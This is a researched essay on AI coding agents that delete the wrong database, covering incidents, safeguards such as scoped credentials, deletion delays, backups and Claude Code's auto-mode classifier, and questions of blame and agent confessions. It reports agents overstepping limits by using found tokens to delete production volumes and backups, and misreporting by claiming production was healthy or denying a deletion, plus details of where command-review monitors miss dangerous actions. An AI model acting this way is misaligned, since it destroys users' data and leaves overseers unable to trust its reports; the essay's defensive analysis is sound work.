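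A model may not act on ambiguity even when it can recognise it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often identified a question as ambiguous when told to judge it, but answered directly when just asked the question. The test didn't involve agents, but it suggests making an agent list all the resources that fit a request before it chooses one, since the model may already have the knowledge it needs.

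A second objection is that people stop reading questions that come too often. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite. If Dina approves without reading nine times out of ten, a question removes only a tenth of the risk, and 270 of the 300 minutes remain. The decision rule then favours checks more strongly, and checks also reduce the number of questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supervises several tasks. An agent that searches on one task saves that person's attention for the others, and an agent that asks can do other work while it waits.

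The wording of the question matters too. Dina can easily say yes to "Proceed with the reset?", but she has to pick a database if the agent asks, "Should I empty `shop` (4,212 customers, last order two minutes ago) or `shop_staging` (30 customers, last order on Tuesday)?" The numbers may also alert her to a mistake that she wouldn't have noticed in an address.

The agent can also ask fewer questions by doing the uncontroversial part first. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes only the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest, while an overeager one also deletes `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. If Dina asks the agent to delete "old branches", it can delete `summer-sale`, which is old by any definition, and ask one question about the other four.

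Finally, the user may not know which copy is live. SaaStr's team would probably have said confidently that the development database was separate from the live one. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's simulated customer always answered correctly, but real users won't always do so. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that a user was unlikely to know, while the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked what the user had seen go wrong.

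For a deletion, the agent can do the same by looking up the address itself and asking Dina about something she can recognise, such as whether she wants to keep the customer who ordered green tea this morning. If she doesn't know and the checks disagree, the agent can wait for a colleague who does. Dina might lose half an hour by waiting until the next day, but that is still better than deleting now and risking an average loss of 300 minutes.

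## Which safeguards work after the wrong resource has been chosen?

Dina's agent can run its checks, ask a sensible question and still choose the wrong database if she answers in a hurry or a setting changes after the check. Then only something outside the agent can stop the reset or undo it. The most useful question about any such safeguard, as with the agent's own checks, is whether it relies on the same mistaken fact as the agent.

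Some safeguards would stop one of the tea shop's two accidents, the wrong name or the leftover setting, and let the other through.

### Credentials that open one environment

If the agent can use only a staging credential, the production server rejects the reset in both accidents, whatever the agent believes about its target. Whoever issued the credential already decided what it can access, and the agent's mistake can't change that.

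Finer permissions help little when the same identity can write to both staging and production. Kaya and colleagues ran a staging cleanup against production under every combination of permissions and command filters in their experiment. It succeeded every time because the identity that ran it had write access to both environments.

Hosting companies increasingly offer credentials limited to one environment, such as the project tokens in Railway's *Public API*. A separate cloud account for production gives stronger protection, because even a token that controls everything in the staging account does not work in production.

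Separation has to extend to the developer's laptop. A database address often contains a user name and password, so when Dina pasted production's address into her settings, she may have pasted production's credential too. A read-only credential would have been enough to look up the complaint. If she had used one and then forgotten to change the setting back, the reset script would have failed at its first deletion, and the error would have led her to the leftover address.

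A stronger credential left in a forgotten place undermines these safeguards, as PocketOS found. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables and gave the agents restricted permissions. The agents rarely came across the password and used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, but one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it came across it. Abdelwahab describes a Railway connection for agents that leaves no token on the laptop. The customer logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use, and the tokens expire quickly.

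For the tea shop, separation means paying for a second server or account and managing two sets of credentials. Some teams couldn't buy separation in a convenient form until recently. The hosting company Heroku (2026) offered detailed permissions for each application only to Enterprise customers until 20 August, when it extended them to all Teams customers.

An agent that can't reach production also struggles with faults that occur only there. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) argues that limited access holds such agents back more than limited reasoning does. The agent it describes had a sandbox, a separate copy for experiments, that ran an older version than production. The agent couldn't query the sandbox's database directly, and some faults appeared only under production's load. Testing each wrong idea therefore took a full release of new code. A read-only production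 credential would restore some of the missing access without letting the agent delete anything.

Some researchers want to automate least privilege, the practice of giving an identity only the permissions its task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that decide which permissions each task should have. One model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11%. A model that sets permissions from Dina's request would also have to interpret "reset the database", and could make the same mistake as her agent.

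Manually set permissions can interfere less with an agent's work. In Kaya and colleagues' routine tasks, such as marking an order as shipped, the database makers' own least-privilege settings lowered the success rate by at most nine percentage points. By design, those settings also blocked requested changes to a database's structure.

### A database that records what it is

Since version 5, Rails, a toolkit for building websites in the programming language Ruby, has guarded against leftover settings by storing the environment's name in a table inside the database. Before a task that would wipe the database, Rails reads that name and stops if it is on a list of protected environments. In an example from the software company BigBinary, a developer's own setup points at production, and Rails reports that the database is production's and refuses to continue. Richard Schneeman, who worked at Heroku,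 decided to do something about the problem because customers often copied production's settings to their laptops to investigate faults, then wiped production by mistake.

In the forum thread *Alternative proposal to prevent destructive actions on production databases*, another developer later proposed removing the extra table. Rails would instead compare the current connection with production's settings and ask for confirmation if they matched. Schneeman replied that people copy production's connection details into their development settings when they need real data to find a fault. Others supply the address in the terminal, so the settings file doesn't contain it. He wanted "a system where you're safe(r) even when you're not being careful", which meant storing the environment's name in the database.

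This label would stop both of the tea shop's accidents, because Rails reads it from whichever database the command has reached. The label can still be wrong, since Rails sets it to the environment in which somebody ran the migrations. If the tea shop's production database had started as its staging database, the label might still be "staging".

By default, Ruby on Rails protects only an environment named "production", so a team with valuable data in staging has to add "staging" to the protected list. This protection covers only Rails's own database tasks. The Ruby Toolbox's *rails_db_guard* describes an add-on that refuses any connection to a protected database from another environment.

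The check uses one tiny table, but it sometimes gives a false alarm. Developers often load a copy of production's data into a development database, which copies the label too. Hashrocket's *Rails 5 saves environment in the DB* explains that Rails can then report a mismatch until the developer corrects the label.

A team that doesn't use Rails can build something similar in an afternoon. Each database gets a one-row table containing its environment's name, and the reset script reads that row through the connection it is about to use. This works well for databases, but a bucket has no similar protection unless its owner labels it and the deletion tool reads the label.

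### Deletion protection

Several cloud companies let customers turn on deletion protection for a database, which blocks its deletion until someone turns the protection off. Like the Rails label, this setting is attached to the resource and doesn't depend on what the agent believes. If Grigorev had turned it on, Amazon would normally have refused to delete his course platform's database when the agent ran `terraform destroy`.

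The switch protects a database server or storage volume as a whole, but doesn't affect what happens inside it. Dina's reset deletes tables, so it would still run on a protected server. The tea shop also keeps `shop` and `shop_staging` on the same server, so the same switch applies to both.

Protection is most useful when it is controlled by a different person or identity from the one requesting the deletion. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes a rule of this kind for changes that a customer prepares on Railway's website. Only an administrator can apply a batch of changes that would destroy something, and they must also complete a second login step if they have set one up. This causes delays, because anyone who isn't an administrator has to find one whenever they want to remove an old volume.

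### Tools that stop at a reset

Prisma, the database tool behind several of the shadow database accidents, has changed its commands in stages. Madden writes that version 6.5 stopped offering to reset a database whose state it couldn't handle. When version 6.15 detects that an agent is running one of the most destructive commands, it refuses until a person explicitly agrees.

That refusal depends on who runs the command, so it applies equally to staging and production, even when the agent has confused the two. But it passes the decision to Dina, and her approval doesn't correct a leftover setting. She also has to approve every reset of staging, even routine ones.

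Prisma's written rules for agents are meant to reduce those interruptions. An agent that needs a database for a task should create a temporary one and leave alone whatever it finds in `.env`. It may reset the temporary database freely, but any other reset needs a person's approval. These rules suit agents running tests, but they don't help Dina, who wants the existing staging database cleaned.

Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. Its main protection against a wrong target is a marker in each database that records which version of the project's structure that database has. Each migration has a set starting version, and Prisma will not run it on a database at any other version. Madden says this stops a migration when a wrong `.env` file points it at the wrong database.

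The marker identifies a version, though, and two environments can be at the same version. While Dina is testing a new column in staging, staging is one version ahead of production, so Prisma would refuse to run staging's next migration on production. After the release, both are at the same version, so the marker no longer distinguishes them. Teams that follow the usual advice to keep staging and production alike will have matching versions much of the time.

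Another command in Prisma 8, `db update`, stops before it destroys data and lists what it would remove. A developer who agrees accepts only the listed removals, whereas Prisma's older options allowed any data loss. The list protects well against an unexpectedly large deletion. It protects less well against the wrong target, where row counts would help more, because staging and production have the same tables and columns.

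The drawback is that a team can no longer empty its staging database with one Prisma command. Prisma 8 also lacks some features of Prisma 7. Madden announces another service, for databases that Prisma hosts, which would try migrations on a copy and take a backup before running them on the company's side. Neither the developer nor the agent would then need a credential that can change production, so this service would be one of the stronger safeguards, along with separate credentials.

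Some teams forbid certain commands. Engineers at Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, use Claude Code's settings to block the most dangerous ones, including commands that delete a folder and everything in it (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). This ban works even if the agent misidentifies the folder, but it also blocks safe deletions.

More selective rules are limited by what the agent's controls can check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with the program's built-in controls. Those controls match commands, file paths and web domains, but they can't inspect a file's contents or express a rule that depends on the state of the system. An automated count found that they could enforce 16.6% of the instructions, and human reviewers' labels suggest that the true share is lower. "Never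 reset production" is hard to write as such a rule if the same script also resets staging.

### Typing the name again

Some websites make a person type a resource's name before deleting it, as GitHub does for repositories. This helps people because they can click a button without thinking, while typing `shop` gives them a few seconds to notice that the word "staging" is missing.

Having to type a resource's name to confirm its deletion helps an agent much less than it helps a person. If the agent has already decided that "the database" means `shop`, it will type `shop` when a program asks for the name, for the same reason that it put `shop` in the command. Typing the name takes an agent no more attention than anything else it writes. The name can also be meaningless, like the string of letters and digits that identified PocketOS's volume, and repeating such a string can't reveal that the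 resource belongs to production.

A confirmation step can also catch the accident in which the agent has the right database in mind but a wrong setting connects the script to another. Suppose Dina's reset script reads the name of the open database from the server and, without showing it, asks the agent which database it expects to empty. The agent answers `shop_staging`, the server has reported `shop`, and the script stops. If the script instead displays the name and asks the agent to copy it, the two names will match even though the setting is wrong.

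Typing the resource's name takes a person a few seconds per deletion, but requiring it breaks scripts that run overnight with nobody there to type. Those scripts can state the expected name in advance, which preserves the comparison.

### A model that reviews each command

Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before most commands. Its auto mode replaces the user with a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks shell commands and calls to outside services before they run. The agent can read files and edit files inside the project folder without review, because reading changes nothing and those edits are easy to reverse.

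The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also removes the results of commands, since a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the company's set of overeager actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested.

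The review has two stages. A quick first pass gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Type of error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
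| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With both stages, the classifier wrongly stops about one ordinary call in 250, compared with one in 12 for the first stage alone. A wrong block usually leads to a single retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. However, using both stages also lets through more of the dangerous actions than using the first stage alone.

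The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

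This matters for wrong-target errors because Dina did ask for a reset. The classifier's instructions partly address the problem by treating anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Anthropic says the classifier would therefore block both the "cancel my job" and the "old branches" deletions from its incident log. It should likewise block the reset if Dina says "reset the database" and the agent picks `shop`.

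However, the classifier can't determine where a name came from. If Dina's agent deletes a volume she never mentioned, the agent may have found the identifier in a list of staging volumes or invented it. The list is among the results that Anthropic removes, so the classifier can't distinguish the two cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation because removing the results gives better protection against planted instructions.

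In the accident with the leftover setting, the classifier has almost no evidence that the command targets production, because production's address appears nowhere in the messages or the command. It relies on the same information that made the command look correct to the agent.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Part of its case was that people review commands badly. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported earlier. They review plans more closely, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents.

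The company also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

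These testers had no customers' data to lose, so they may have been less careful than Dina would be with her own shop. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas a reset of the wrong database may look ordinary. Neither the testers nor the classifier faced a test designed around that kind of mistake.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode, though, and people who approve commands by hand may work on risky systems more often, which could explain some of the difference.

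Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since its first version, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with invented cases. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% can't replace the 17%, because the invented cases were deliberately malicious and the 17% came from agents that were trying to help.

One of the changes deals directly with mistaken facts. Before a command that could discard a developer's unsaved changes to the code, the classifier now receives the current state of the repository, so it can judge the deletion by what is there, much as Rails reads the label in the database. Anthropic's examples don't include a similar check of a database's contents or identity, such as its name or how many customers it holds. Such a check would address the leftover setting, which the conversation can't reveal.

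In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its author checked against the program on 12 November, says that interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs still start with manual approval.

The classifier uses a little extra computing for each call, which Anthropic no longer charges to Claude Code subscribers. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, according to Vorwerck.

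Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, switches auto mode off when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call himself. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production. The figures for tired testers suggest that this review works better when there are fewer prompts. If Dina lets the classifier handle routine commands and reviews only the few that touch production, she won't have clicked through 50 harmless prompts before the dangerous one appears.

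### Deletion with a delay

Delayed deletion leaves time to undo any deletion, so it can work without identifying which resource the user meant, provided somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends.

Railway added such a delay to deletions on its website before adding one to its API, the interface that programs and agents use. *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) describes a customer's database that wouldn't start on 13 April 2026 because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer tried to remove the unneeded volume but deleted the one with production's data. The report doesn't say whether an agent was involved. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions on the website.

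PocketOS lost its volume through the same API 11 days later. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives that incident as the reason for extending the delay to the API. Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the project's administrators, and a background process then waits. If somebody cancels, Railway removes the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise a separate process detaches the volume from its programs and erases it from the machine. An error in the waiting process also clears the mark, so a fault in Railway's own software should leave the data in place.

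The email gives people a chance to correct a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed. If Dina thinks her agent deleted a staging volume but the email names the production volume, she can cancel the deletion. She would probably notice the loss of a volume in live use anyway, because the website would stop working. The delay is least helpful for things that people rarely use. If an agent deletes the storage in November that holds the accountant's yearly tax report, nobody will miss it until January.

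The 48-hour grace period can also be inconvenient. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer couldn't set up a new copy of a program because the old volume still counted towards the account's limit. Railway told another customer, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), that nobody could shorten the period. A third, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, saw the volume still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating the command. An agent could easily make the same mistake. Marking each waiting volume in the list as "scheduled for deletion" would be safer.

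Other systems keep a copy for a while. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a 2026 change under which some deletions of storage volumes first create a snapshot, a saved copy that Snowflake deletes later. The customer may have to pay for the snapshots. Apache Cassandra, a database system, takes a snapshot by default before it deletes or empties a table. In Kaya and colleagues' trials with the default set-up, agents destroyed protected rows in Cassandra 62 times, and the snapshots restored the rows every time. ClickHouse, another database system, lets users restore a deleted table for 480 seconds. This reversed many of the losses there, but the researchers tried the recovery within seconds of the mistake, and a developer who noticed it after the 480 seconds would be too late.

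Railway's delay applies only to deleting whole volumes. If Dina's reset deletes the tables inside `shop`, the volume remains and there is no pending deletion to cancel. Kaya and colleagues found that four widely used database systems, PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, cannot undo a completed deletion unless somebody has prepared for it.

### Backups out of the agent's reach

The usual safeguard is a backup, which works whatever mistake led to the deletion, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too. Kaya and colleagues point out that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, the data was recovered from somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

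Agents will delete a backup they can access, because a spare copy of a table looks like clutter. Kaya and colleagues kept a copy of the orders table beside the original. In the default set-up, 392 trials ended with protected rows permanently lost, and in 215 of those the agents had destroyed only the copy. In 154 of the 215, the task told the agent to remove everything except a list of tables, and the backup was not on the list. In the other 61, the agent had to free disk space, and deleting the backup was the easiest way to do it.

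To test backups without a model, the researchers scripted 22 typical mistakes and ran those that applied on the same four database systems. Without a backup, 15 to 18 of the mistakes permanently destroyed protected rows on each system. With the minimum backup that each system's makers describe, none did. The researchers took that backup just before the mistakes, so there were no newer orders to lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, so a team should check its user accounts after a restore.

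If the tea shop backs up at two in the morning and the agent empties `shop` at four in the afternoon, the backup is missing 14 hours of orders. Point-in-time recovery can restore most of them because it also saves each change as it happens, so Dina can return the database to its state at 3:59. Railway added this for PostgreSQL databases in May 2026. Dina would still have to find out when the reset happened and merge in any orders placed between the reset and the restore.

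Backups take up storage, and somebody has to practise restoring them. Otherwise the team may learn during an emergency that the newest usable copy is three months old, as Crane did. Keeping backups under a separate identity adds a little more work, because the agent that tidies everything else can't delete the old ones.

Backups can also miss a production resource if they are chosen using the same misleading name that fooled the agent. Suppose the owner of the tea shop sets up nightly backups for every bucket labelled "production", but the bucket that holds all the invoices is still called `tea-test`. An agent that relies on the name will delete that bucket, and there will be no copy because the backup program relied on the same name.

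## Is the fault in the model, the operator or the set-up?

Jer Crane and Alexey Grigorev each lost a production database in 2026 to an agent running a Claude model, and both got the data back from a copy they hadn't been able to see. Crane blames the companies that sold him his tools, while Grigorev blames himself.

### Crane's case and Grigorev's

Crane expects people to say he should have used a better model. He answers that PocketOS was paying for the most capable one in the industry and had given it explicit safety rules, as the vendors advise. He describes the loss as a failure of Cursor, of Railway and of the way the backups worked, and he criticizes Railway most because its faults lie in the platform's design and affect every customer. A model that ignores its instructions still can't delete a volume with a token that has no permission to delete. Crane therefore wants platforms to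 require a confirmation that an agent can't supply by itself, such as a text message to the owner. He put off the question of how much the model was to blame, and his list of failures omits his own decision to keep a token where an agent could read it.

Grigorev writes, "This incident was my fault". He had treated Terraform's commands as work he could delegate, which removed the last check before a deletion, and he had never fully tested restoring his backups. A commenter called grizmaldi was harsher in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), a Hacker News thread that dsr12 started. Grizmaldi wrote that Terraform prints a plan so that somebody can check it before applying it, and that it doesn't matter whether a person or a bot types the command. Tom's Hardware also blames improper supervision in *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including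 its database and snapshots*.

When Grigorev spoke to Rootly, he still took responsibility and didn't blame Claude, but he said the real problem was a process that let the agent reach production at all. He teaches AI engineering and doesn't want to give up a tool that saves him so much time, so he has reasons to be lenient with the agent, much as Crane had reasons to be hard on Railway.

The prompt may also be at fault. Anthropic gives the vagueness of "clean up old branches" as one reason to block that deletion, and Ji and colleagues traced most of the wrong targets in their tests to vague naming. But a clearer request would not have saved either database. Crane hadn't asked for a deletion, and Grigorev's first instructions for the cleanup were careful, though he later made the mistake of accepting a shortcut.

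The PocketOS volume would have survived if the agent had stopped at the login problem, if the token had covered only domains, or if Crane had stored the token somewhere else. Because the loss had several causes, it is more useful to ask who could most easily have prevented it than to look for a single one. Railway could narrow its tokens' permissions once for everybody, whereas each customer would have to find every stray token on every laptop. That supports Crane's emphasis on the platform, but it doesn't rule out fault in the model, because its developer could also make it less likely to search for tokens.

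### Amazon against the Financial Times

The most public argument over blame concerns Amazon. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system Amazon's cloud customers use to explore their costs had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December (Rosner-Uddin, 2026, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*). Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving the company's AI tools.

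Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the claim about a second event "entirely false".

The two sides flatly contradict each other about the second outage, but much less about the first. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, the company called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites the newspaper's report that the tools had an operator's permissions and that no colleague had to review their changes. Amazon confirms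 that it now requires such reviews for access to production. Both sides therefore accept that the access was too broad.

Broad access explains why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same error, but notes that in this case the agent made it. Amazon's claim that AI played no part is right only if an engineer with the same access and the same problem would have been about as likely to delete the environment. Nobody has published evidence that would settle this. Amazon also has an interest in the answer, because it sells Kiro by subscription. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use.

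It isn't clear that this was a wrong-target error. If Kiro meant to delete and rebuild the live system, it acted on the system it intended to and chose a drastic repair.

A similar dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents seen by two news organisations first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

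### People have done the same

Companies were publishing accounts of people acting on the wrong target long before agents could run commands, which supports Amazon's claim that a person could make such a mistake.

In 2010 an engineer at GitHub was upgrading the system that tests new code. GitHub's *Today's Outage* explains that the tests destroyed and re-created their database before every run, and that a configuration error made them run against the production database. DigitalOcean's *Update on the April 5th, 2017 Outage* (2017) describes how the hosting company lost its main database in much the same way, because an automated test had production credentials. Both accidents resemble Dina's leftover setting, since the tests ran as usual and nobody chose to run them on production.

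GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer at the code-hosting company emptied a data folder on the wrong server. After heavy load that evening, the standby database had stopped receiving updates from the main one, and the engineer had to empty the standby's data folder to restart the copying. At about half past eleven, the engineer emptied the main server's folder instead. The servers were called `db1.cluster.gitlab.com` and `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but about 300 GB had already been deleted.

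Atlassian, which makes project management software, ran the right command with the wrong identifiers when it tried to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites (Atlassian, 2022). The team that requested the deletion had passed on the identifiers of the whole sites instead of the app's. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and deleted an app or a site accordingly. Colleagues had reviewed the script, but they checked how it called the interface and not the identifiers. A test in staging couldn't catch the mistake because the identifiers didn't exist there. A first run on 30 production sites worked because that list dated from before the mix-up. The next run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

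In all four cases, as in the agents' errors, the command suited its intended target, the system accepted the credentials, and nothing in the tools checked that the target was the one people wanted. GitHub responded by making production unreachable from the machine that runs the tests, and Grigorev gave Rootly the same advice about agents 16 years later.

An agent can differ from these engineers in whether it notices its mistake and in how it looks for credentials. The GitLab engineer realised what was happening and stopped it, whereas Wisp's agent emptied production and then reported that it was healthy. The agent at the personal website did soon notice its own mistake. None of the four post-mortems describes anyone searching unrelated files for a working credential.

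Some remedies also work less well for agents than for engineers. GitLab decided to make the server's name more obvious in the prompt, the text that a terminal displays before each command. That helps an engineer looking at the screen, but an agent often receives only a command's output, so it might never see the new label. An agent may also bypass warnings by using the option that skips them, as Madden described. An engineer remembers a night like GitLab's for years, but an agent starts its next session with no record of it unless somebody writes it down.

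None of the companies blamed one person. GitLab kept asking "why?" until it found that nobody was responsible for testing the backups. Atlassian's founders wrote that "the buck stops with us". Engineers have good reasons to avoid blaming individuals, since people hide mistakes they expect to be punished for, and a new hire in the same position would make the same error. But an agent won't hide a mistake for fear of losing its job, and its developer can retrain it and send the improvement to every customer. Engineers who examine only settings and access tokens in a post-mortem will miss that repair.

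### Anthropic's four sources of dangerous action

Anthropic's post on Claude Code gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. Two, overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, cover most of the incidents. The others are prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, and a misaligned model, which Anthropic describes as one that pursues a goal of its own.

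| Source | What goes wrong | Incidents that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent goes further than the user would approve | PocketOS; the deletion during Lemkin's freeze at Replit |
| Honest mistake | The agent is wrong about a resource or about what a command will affect | Grigorev's course platform; Wisp; the personal website at Supabase |
| Prompt injection | An attacker's text redirects the agent | None |
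| Misaligned model | The agent pursues its own goal | None that anybody has shown |

PocketOS belongs in two rows if its agent also mistook the volume for a staging resource. The Kiro case can't be assigned to a row until someone explains why the agent decided to rebuild the environment.

Anthropic writes that it looks for misaligned models before each release and doesn't currently see them in practice, though it is judging its own products by a fairly narrow definition of misalignment. It also points out that blocking the action is the defence in all four cases. That is true before the command runs. Afterwards the cause matters, because labelling the database might prevent another honest mistake but would do little to stop an agent that knows it is exceeding its instructions.

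### Told never to guess

When Crane asked his agent for an explanation, it first quoted a rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and wrote that it had guessed. Crane says the rules it then cited match Cursor's instructions and his project's.

One can argue that such an agent is misaligned, even though it meant no harm. Crane wanted an agent that stops when it doesn't know, and he had put that in writing, but the agent used a token it had found to delete a volume nobody had asked it to touch. Giving more weight to finishing the task than to staying within its limits would be enough to cause this, even without a secret goal. If a model does that regularly, its priorities differ from its user's, and the difference will matter more as people give it access to more things.

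The reply is that the agent only lacked a fact, and would have left the volume alone if somebody had told it that production's data was there. If it believed the deletion would stay within staging, it didn't think it was risking customers' data. A rule against guessing helps only an agent that notices it is guessing, and no agent could obey the rule to the letter, since any reading of a phrase like "the database" involves some guesswork. The other rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, so strictly it doesn't cover deleting a storage volume.

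The missing fact can explain why the agent deleted production instead of staging, but not why it deleted anything without being asked or why it didn't look the volume up first. At Wisp, where the agent seems to have misunderstood its command, a missing fact may explain the whole error.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the PocketOS task many times, telling some copies of the agent that the volume holds production data, some that it holds test data, and some nothing. If agents delete the volume even when told it holds production data, they have the wrong priorities. If they delete it when told nothing but not when told it holds production data, they are treating "I don't know" as "it's fine", which Crane's rule forbids. A mention of production barely deterred Ji and colleagues' agents, which is weak evidence of a problem with priorities.

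### What a confession is worth

Crane presents the agent's reply as an admission "on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to treat the details with caution because some of them come from the chatbot.

A language model keeps no separate record of its reasons. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the model wrote a plausible answer based on the text of the session, including its rules, its commands and his question. The answer may well be right, but a model that had deleted the volume for some other reason could have written the same thing, since the rules were there to quote and the user plainly wanted an account of what had gone wrong.

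Models can apologise for things they never did. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes telling ChatGPT that it had once urged a company to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. ChatGPT apologised for the advice. Lemkin got an apology from Replit's agent too, but Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* points out that he had berated the agent and asked it to write one. According to Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*, the agent had earlier denied deleting the database, and there is no reason to treat its later confession as better evidence than that denial.

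*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well such explanations track a model's judgement. It asked six models to work out which answer a teenager had written, told them the truth, and asked them to explain their choices. Models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model and could describe the bias fluently, but it was also the most biased. It was the least accurate and the most confident when it judged without knowing who had written the answers.

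An agent's explanation is also a poor guide to its future behaviour. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents played a repeated game in which they could cooperate with or betray a partner, and then gave a reason for apologising or not. Agents that had betrayed their partner and said they wanted to repair trust still differed considerably in how they played afterwards. The partner saw these reasons before the next move, so we can't tell from the experiment what effect the reasons themselves had.

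Training may make confessions more reliable. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* relays an MIT Technology Review report that OpenAI's researchers can get a model to explain how it did a task and, most of the time, admit to bad behaviour. That helps a user who doesn't know what happened, but Crane already knew and wanted to know why.

An investigator can still use a confession as a list of things to check. With a complete session log, for instance, they could check the PocketOS agent's statement that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. They couldn't use the log to confirm its statement that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging, unless the agent wrote down that guess before it acted. That second statement is the only direct evidence that the PocketOS deletion was a wrong-target error.

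### How one wrong deletion becomes many

Each agent in these incidents destroyed the data of one company or project, but a single wrong input at Atlassian led a script to delete 883 sites. The script took about a second and a half per site, and Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions followed a standard procedure. The company knew how to restore one site but had no tools for restoring hundreds at once, so some customers waited up to 14 days. Atlassian had also deleted some customers' contact details, so they couldn't report the problem in the usual way.

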